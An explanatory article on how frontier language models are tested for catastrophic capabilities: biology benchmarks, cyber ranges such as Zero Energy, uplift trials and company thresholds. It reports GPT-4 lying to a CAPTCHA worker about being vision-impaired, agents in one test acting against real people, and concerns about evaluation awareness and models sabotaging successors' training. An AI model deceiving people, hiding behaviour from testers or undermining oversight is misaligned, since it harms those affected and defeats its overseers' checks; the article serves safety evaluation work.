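# Testing Frontier Language Models for Catastrophic Capabilities: Stress Tests, Forecasts and Their Limits

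## What is tested and why

Tests for catastrophic capabilities examine whether advanced AI models can do things that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough scale of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The companies that build the models run most of these tests. Independent organisations and government institutes run others, often in the few weeks before a release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, which protections to put around it and, more rarely, whether to continue training it.

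The models tested are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, and then from practice on tasks, to produce prose, computer code and commands for other software. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. An *agent* is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Testing what a model can explain about network intrusion in a chat therefore doesn't show what it could do as an agent with a command line and eight hours.

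### Why developers have to test

A language model acquires its skills in training. Its developers write code that sets up a network with a vast number of adjustable values and a procedure for adjusting them until the outputs score well, but the code contains no routine for finding security flaws or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Nobody can yet read the values well enough to list a model's skills from them. The training plan is a somewhat better guide, since more computing power and data generally make a model more capable, but developers can't use it to predict which skills will appear or when. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, a company could end up with a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without having sought any of these skills.

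Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, but a weak score can be hard to interpret. It may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or ran into a refusal. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Inadequate elicitation can produce a *false negative*, a test result that misses a capability or behaviour the model has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published rules of twelve companies, seven of which said they intended to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model.

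### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Testers may examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards work. A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute substantially to large-scale harm, whether or not it is inclined to do it. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists shutdown. *Safeguards* are measures that keep people from using a capable model for harm, such as trained refusals, filters and access limits. Evidence about one of these often reveals very little about the others. When a model refuses to discuss anthrax, for example, testers learn nothing about what it knows.

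*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) illustrates this separation. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received the same underlying OpenAI model in several configurations. One had no biological safeguards, one had the separate filtering programs switched off, and others had all the safeguards that customers would meet. On biology benchmarks, the model was highly capable, but not much more so than its predecessors. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas earlier models had tended to refuse them in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so testing only the finished product would have missed the gap.

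Some companies base their product range on the same separation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Propensity is probably the hardest of these to measure. An agent's success in breaking into a test network is good evidence that it can break into similar networks. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, because the model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. This ability or tendency to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*.

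Shevlane and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself applies them harmfully. This puts capability first, because weak safeguards matter little while a model can't do the harm. Once it can, the developer needs strong evidence about both the model's propensity to cause harm and the safeguards.

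### One example, from threat to decision

Testers cannot directly measure whether a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, so they begin with a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a capability would lead to harm and who or what would cause it. In this case, the attacker is a person with some scientific training but no specialist experience. The steps run from choosing a pathogen, through obtaining and producing it, to releasing it. Experts then ask where such a person would fail. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes, in its account of OpenAI's early weapons tests, that information alone is not enough. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing requirements make hard to get.

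The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers, explains how testers turn a scenario like this into something they can score. The check that takes the fewest resources compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. This works until the benchmarks reach *saturation*, when models score so high that the benchmarks no longer distinguish between them. If the new model does better than the old one, the testers look at bottlenecks. For example, if experts believe that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most novices, the testers check whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol.

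If no clear bottleneck remains, testers can simulate a long stretch of the scenario. Novices attempt a stand-in for the core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The difference measures *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search. A simulation takes far more time and money than a benchmark, but it doesn't depend on the experts guessing the right bottleneck.

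How much uplift is too much is a matter of judgement, and developers try to decide in advance. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add protections or stop. Developers word these thresholds differently. In the texts that METR collected, OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold is additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon of catastrophic potential *and deploy it*.

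Making and using a weapon is harder than only making one, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Using a 2021 baseline, from before ChatGPT, keeps a new model from looking harmless merely because earlier models already gave much the same help.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if the company plans no release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a separate report on safeguards, which the group reads alongside the capability findings. These rules may change. *OpenAI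 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

When a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, the company runs filters that block dangerous exchanges and maintains security controls. It exempts trusted users from the filters and pays outsiders who find ways around them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links judgments about capability to a decision about safeguards. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. It also judged, with "some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts a team would need for a novel one. It released Fable 5.1 with the biological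 safeguards it had already built for Fable 5.

### The main domains

The threat models METR found most often in company policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer policies include loss of control, which goes by several names.

Most companies treat biology and chemistry together, and some add radiological and nuclear weapons. They commonly separate a model's help with known weapons from its help with new ones. For new weapons, Anthropic's concern is that a model could help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs cause an outcome at least as bad as COVID-19.

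Tests of hacking can come much closer to the real act. Testers have an agent attack a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network, and see how far it gets. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this level as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

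Automated AI research is tested because it could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI makes two years' worth of progress in one for reasons that likely relate to automation. The second condition is demanding because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double speed would bring 9 × 9 = 81. One common measure of models' progress is the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

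Loss of control covers harm that a model does against its developers' wishes. In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned about models used widely inside AI companies, where they could sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. No single test score could rule this out, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that monitoring and other measures would probably catch some of the harm. It lists undetected evaluation awareness as one of the limitations. This argument resembles a *safety case*, which uses evidence to argue in a structured way that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases.

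### Origins in 2023

Much of this practice goes back to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In August 2022 the company began recruiting outside experts for *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that some of them put the same weapons questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and that GPT-4 saved time, in some cases several hours, with no loss of accuracy. In this rough forerunner of today's uplift trials, the red teamers picked the questions themselves. Many of the model's answers were too vague or faulty to use, and the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

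The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Its staff turned the model into a simple agent by running it in a loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The component tasks included conducting a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs.

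GPT-4 was ineffective at the whole task. OpenAI reported two obvious gaps in the testing. The testers could not train the model further for the task, and they did not have the final version, which was better in some relevant respects.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. A human had suggested and facilitated much of what the model did, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains from the testers' fuller report, though the story is usually told as one of spontaneous cunning. The false excuse did come from GPT-4, but the episode is weak evidence that the model could have managed the scheme alone.

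Two months after GPT-4's release, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and other organisations turned such exercises into a general programme. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, and proposed that test results should inform, or even bind, decisions about training, release and security.

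Companies soon made that connection in their policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that limited deployment or development based on risk level, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so. California has since written the idea into law for large developers, and the European Union has put it into a code of practice.

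### Who runs the tests

Developers know their own models best, but they also have an interest in favorable results. Shevlane and colleagues considered internal testing irreplaceable because company researchers know a model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders. They also wanted external researchers and auditors to evaluate models, but called the external evaluation ecosystem under-developed.

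More organisations outside the AI companies now test frontier models. The Alignment Research Center's testing team became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023 and is known for its work on agents and AI research. Its test results for Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from automated research. Apollo Research focuses on tendencies such as deception, and the security company Irregular specialises in hacking tests. In November 2023, Britain founded the first government body for testing AI models, now called the UK AI Security Institute. It has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Both the institute and Apollo contributed alignment tests to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

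All of these outsiders depend on the developer for access before a release, and they work fast. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

### Measuring this model and predicting the next

Most of the tests described so far measure existing models. Developers also need to know about future models, since strong safeguards and security take time to build and some of the thresholds apply during training. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed that before a large training run, a developer should test its earlier models and smaller experimental ones, and try to forecast the planned model's results. The developer would then test the new model at regular intervals during the run.

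Developers are under growing pressure to predict what their models will be able to do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. A forecast can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is sound, because a skill may appear sooner than the trend suggested, or the next model may need a different test. Anthropic acknowledges the second problem in its own policy, saying that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

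## Exam questions, hacking tasks and simulated networks

Most tests of dangerous capabilities run automatically. Software gives a model questions or tasks and scores its output, so testers can repeat the same test on every new model without a person grading each answer. The simplest tests resemble school exams, while in the most realistic ones testers instruct an agent to break into a simulated company network. Realistic tests take longer to build and cost more to run, so there are thousands of exam questions on hazardous subjects, hundreds of hacking tasks and only a handful of simulated networks.

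### Questions on hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used question set that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. Because publishing questions and answers about how to build weapons would be dangerous, they asked instead about related knowledge that someone with the dangerous knowledge would probably also have, and removed sensitive items before publication. A high score is therefore indirect evidence even about whether a model has the dangerous knowledge.

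The multiple-choice format also inflates models' scores. Blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average, and a model may recognise a correct option that it would never have produced unprompted. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat four-option scores as an upper limit on what a model would recall in its own words.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to laboratory work. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to its 322 questions, some of which include images. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong and asks what could explain or fix it. Much of the knowledge needed is tacit, meaning people learn it in the lab and seldom write it down. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. With five statements there are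 2^5 = 32 possible answers, so guessing earns about 3%.

The test also has an expert baseline. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. Without the baseline, 43.8% would look like a poor score. But a low expert average can mean that the questions are hard, that the experts rushed, or that some questions have debatable answers.

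Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a model could carry out a plan or guide a novice through one. The person who wrote the question has already done much of the work by noticing that something went wrong, selecting the relevant facts and listing the candidate explanations. In a real project, someone has to do all of that, choose the next step, carry it out by hand and repeat the process many times. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of going right, and no mistake can be repaired, the whole plan works about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

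Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, using the same procedure to measure what each model knew, how well it resisted a persistent questioner, and how usable its answers were once it gave in. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so a knowledge score is a loose guide to the other two. The study did not cover long autonomous projects or physical work. Its automated judge also gave scores 18 to 24 points higher than three human experts did on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

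Question sets are most useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A model that can't explain why a cell culture died, for example, is unlikely to help a novice fix a failing experiment. Models that answer correctly need further testing.

### Short hacking tasks

Computer security allows a more direct test, because a model can attempt the hacking itself and software can check whether it succeeded. In the usual format, "capture the flag", testers hide a short string of characters in a system so that a model can reach it only by getting past the system's security. A program then compares the model's answer with the hidden string. Guessing the string is practically impossible, and nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds convincing.

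Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such tasks in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), an early attempt to put the programme of Shevlane and colleagues into practice. They tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could acquire resources and run copies of itself) and self-reasoning (whether it could reason about and change its own setup). The models handled simple hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

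Phuong and colleagues' battery of tests is now mainly of historical interest, but one of its ideas still addresses a common problem. When every model scores zero on a hard task, testers can't tell which models came close. Phuong and colleagues had a human expert step in when an agent got stuck, and they measured the help in bits. Picking the one useful action out of eight that the model proposed counted as three bits, since 2^3 = 8. A falling number of bits would show progress before any model solved the task alone.

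The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now has 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst, and the hardest typically require ten or more years in the field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's comparison from the summer of 2026, used 70 of these tasks so that it could include older models. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, on each attempt. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so reliably solving one more would raise a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

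GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anybody can download and run it), matched the best closed models from four months earlier on these short tasks. On AISI's simulated networks, it was nearly seven months behind the best closed models. AISI regards the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. When an attack stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

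### Why the number of attempts matters

AISI's choice of five attempts affects what its scores mean. Suppose that a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on any one attempt. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a *p* = 0.1 chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. A tester who allowed one attempt would record a failure nine times out of ten, even though an attacker who tried ten times would probably succeed.

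The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which often isn't true. If a model lacks an idea that a task requires, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help. An average success rate can hide this. Suppose one model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts per task, the first would still solve 50%, but the second would solve 99.9%.

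It therefore helps when testers publish both figures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that OpenAI's model averaged 59% on ten long attack scenarios but solved nine of them at least once.

Cost limits how many attempts an attacker can make. By AISI's estimate, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with the cheap model for the price of one with the expensive model. If the cheap model had even a 2% chance each time, 71 attempts would give it a 76% chance overall. (DeepSeek's model stalled early on that network, so its real chance may well have been zero.)

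Repeated attempts also matter more in some settings than in others. On a watched network, the first failure might alert the defenders. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a success, which is usually easy in hacking because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. A novice who collects ten different answers about a failed experiment can't tell which one is right, so single-attempt accuracy is probably the more relevant figure for biology.

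### The Last Ones

Short tasks don't test whether a model can combine its skills over a long attack. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test this. It simulates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with a planted chain of weaknesses. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Because the route is fixed, AISI can count the steps a model completes, so it could measure progress well before any model finished the attack.

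Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, The Decoder reported. AISI then tested a later version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

With only ten runs each, two models with the same true success rate, say 45%, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The rise from three successes to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, though the results on Cooling Tower point the same way. Test results apply only to the version tested because, as AISI concluded, a later version of an already announced model can be notably more capable.

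The Last Ones was also an easy target in some respects. It had no defenders responding to the attack and no defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It published results for the hardest one on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

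Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's builders worked through the likely threats, put the design through a security review, and did not deliberately add any vulnerabilities. The security company SpecterOps helped to build the network, and its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated security software on the machines (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The agent started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials for the company's systems. AISI told the agent only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

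GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which many headlines cited, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

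AISI also noted that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it on first use. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, as writing that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", though he gave no figure. Some coverage contrasted the five months with the five hours taken to solve the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

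Twelve successes out of twelve are quite strong statistical evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are weaker evidence about performance on other networks.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is sensible for measuring capability, but the results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The security software ran automatically, and no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. The test therefore did not establish whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

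A misconfiguration probably matters more for interpreting the result. It let the models reach internal systems from the start that AISI had meant them to break into first. They had no credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside. So the runs are good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from within, and weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

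The simulated company was also simpler than most real ones, with no cloud systems, real users or buildup of old equipment. An intruder therefore had less to navigate, but also lacked many of the usual ways in. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one Windows protection that worked badly inside the simulation, and that the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Internet access was off throughout. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute had tightened its access controls after agents in an earlier test acted against real people.

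Other limits could have made the models look weaker than they are. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling". Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is arguably the more immediate concern.

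### Real software

Irregular takes a different approach to realism with FrontierCyber. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a concrete objective that testers can verify, and nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorted the challenges by how difficult it predicted they would be:

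| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Only the Elite level clearly differed from the others in difficulty. The predictions evidently did not match how difficult the challenges were for these models, which makes it hard to infer from a model's success at one level how close it is to succeeding at the next.

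While attempting the challenges, Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system and another on an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had described, which answers a common doubt about hacking tests. Astra also broke into a component of a common browser, but Irregular had disabled a protective layer that would normally have contained the attack.

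Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI, however, watched the same model take over a hardened network 11 times. The two organisations were probably measuring different things. A network has many parts, and an intruder may exploit the way they fit together even when each is well protected. The models in Zero Energy also had their accidental head start.

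### Saturation

Irregular's shorter tasks show how a test becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% on evading detection. A tester who used only the network tasks would have seen a gain of six points, while the number of challenges solved on FrontierCyber more than doubled. Because Astra already scores 100% on the network and exploitation tasks, they can't show whether a later model is more capable.

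Testers can rebuild a saturated test with new material. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. Older vulnerabilities often have published fixes and explanations, which may have been in a model's training data, so the 100% may partly reflect memorization. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. Testers can't separate these effects using the two scores alone. They could learn more by running the original test on capable models whose training ended before the vulnerabilities in that test became public.

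Rebuilding also has drawbacks. A set of recent vulnerabilities soon becomes outdated, because explanations of them will end up in the training data of later models. Scores from different versions also can't be compared directly, which makes it harder to estimate how fast hacking ability is doubling. And if testers choose new items because current models fail them, those models start at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledged this effect in its tests of whether people can talk a model out of its refusals. Its attack prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score lower than GPT-6 Astra.

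Replacement tests may not last long either. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* cites a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Slater has some commercial interest in the claim because Armadin sells AI-based security testing, but Zero Energy's short life fits it well.

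GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, with no model in between. Success rates on the range therefore can't show how far the two Astra models exceed what it demands, or which of them is better. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, and about two-fifths of the money. Slater wants the next generation of benchmarks to record how much effort and money an attack takes, and whether a model can sustain longer and more sophisticated attacks.

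## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Uplift trials directly measure how much a person gains by using a model. The model's own test scores don't measure this, because novices may ask the wrong questions, misread a correct answer or believe a false one, and experts may already know most of what the model could tell them.

### How a trial works

Uplift trials are designed like randomised medical trials. The organisers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model, such as students with a little training in biology, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group has only ordinary resources such as search engines, textbooks and videos. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated or technically skilled might choose the model, and the organisers could not tell how much of any difference in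 results was due to the model. With enough participants, random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly between the groups.

Experts then grade the work without knowing which group produced it, so their expectations can't affect the marks. But the participants know whether they have a chatbot, so part of any effect may come from their confidence or disappointment. Finally, the organisers compare the groups' success rates, accuracy or speed.

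Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the model also attempt the task alone. If it does just as well without a person, the person may be doing little more than passing on its answers.

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute task, usually a written plan or harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. Researchers know little about how well people's performance on the substitute predicts their ability to build a weapon.

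### Differences, ratios and odds

Testers can express uplift as the difference between two success rates or as their ratio. In this invented example, 100 people attempt each task without the model and another 100 attempt it with the model.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 3 points | 4.0 | 4.1 |
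| Easier task | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

On the hard task, the model quadruples the success rate, but 96 people in 100 still fail. On the easier task, it multiplies the success rate by only 1.6 but produces ten times as many additional successes. The ratio on the hard task would also have halved if just one more person had succeeded without the model.

The last column compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. On the easier task, the odds are 80/20 = 4 with the model and 50/50 = 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 4. Statisticians often use odds ratios for technical reasons, but readers can easily mistake this one for a fourfold increase in the success rate.

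Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the simple ratio because it allows comparisons between trials that use different scales. When nobody can do a task unaided, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a warning that the model has created a new capability. In a small trial, though, this could happen by chance. If 10% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of ten will have no successes about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

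Knowing both the difference and the ratio between success rates with and without the model helps in judging risk. The difference multiplied by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional successes, while the ratio is the factor by which the model increases an existing danger.

### Attack plans on paper

The early trials measured planning. RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts judged how viable the plans were. In figures Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, the teams with a model scored 0.94 times as high as those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 15 teams, four to six in each condition, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

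OpenAI's trial, also published in 2024, involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the result at most a mild uplift. Each comparison involved two groups of 25 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

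Anthropic found larger effects with newer models. In its 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.5 times as high as the control group. The difference was significant and contributed to Anthropic's decision to add protections. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the ratio was 1.7, which was not significant.

The same trial included Claude Sonnet 3.7 for comparison. Its ratio was 1.5, compared with 2.1 in an earlier Anthropic trial of the same kind. The model had not changed, so the gap must come from different participants, changes to the task or the grading, or chance. Because a single model's ratio can vary this much between trials, the difference between 1.7 and 2.5 for two models is weak evidence that one is more dangerous.

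These ratios also compare marks rather than chances of success. A plan that earns 2.5 times as many marks can still contain a mistake that would ruin the attack. In Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The gain was significant, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. It was far clearer than the gain OpenAI's experts got from GPT-4 two years earlier, though the tasks and scoring differed.

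*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning trial from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers decided in advance who counted as a non-expert, which parts of an attack a plan had to cover and how large an effect had to be to count as material. Without such rules, organisers could choose definitions that made the results look better after seeing the data.

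The trial had three groups. One planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and then revised the plan with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues could therefore estimate separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. However, no group revised its plans without the model, so the second estimate may include improvement that came from the extra day of work.

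Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written each one. Some plans written with the model's help contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer would have reported a danger in more than one domain if it had looked only at the quality of the instructions, and would have missed the radiological uplift if it had tested only biology.

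### Novices in a laboratory

Planning an experiment and carrying it out are different skills. The largest trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols or teacher.

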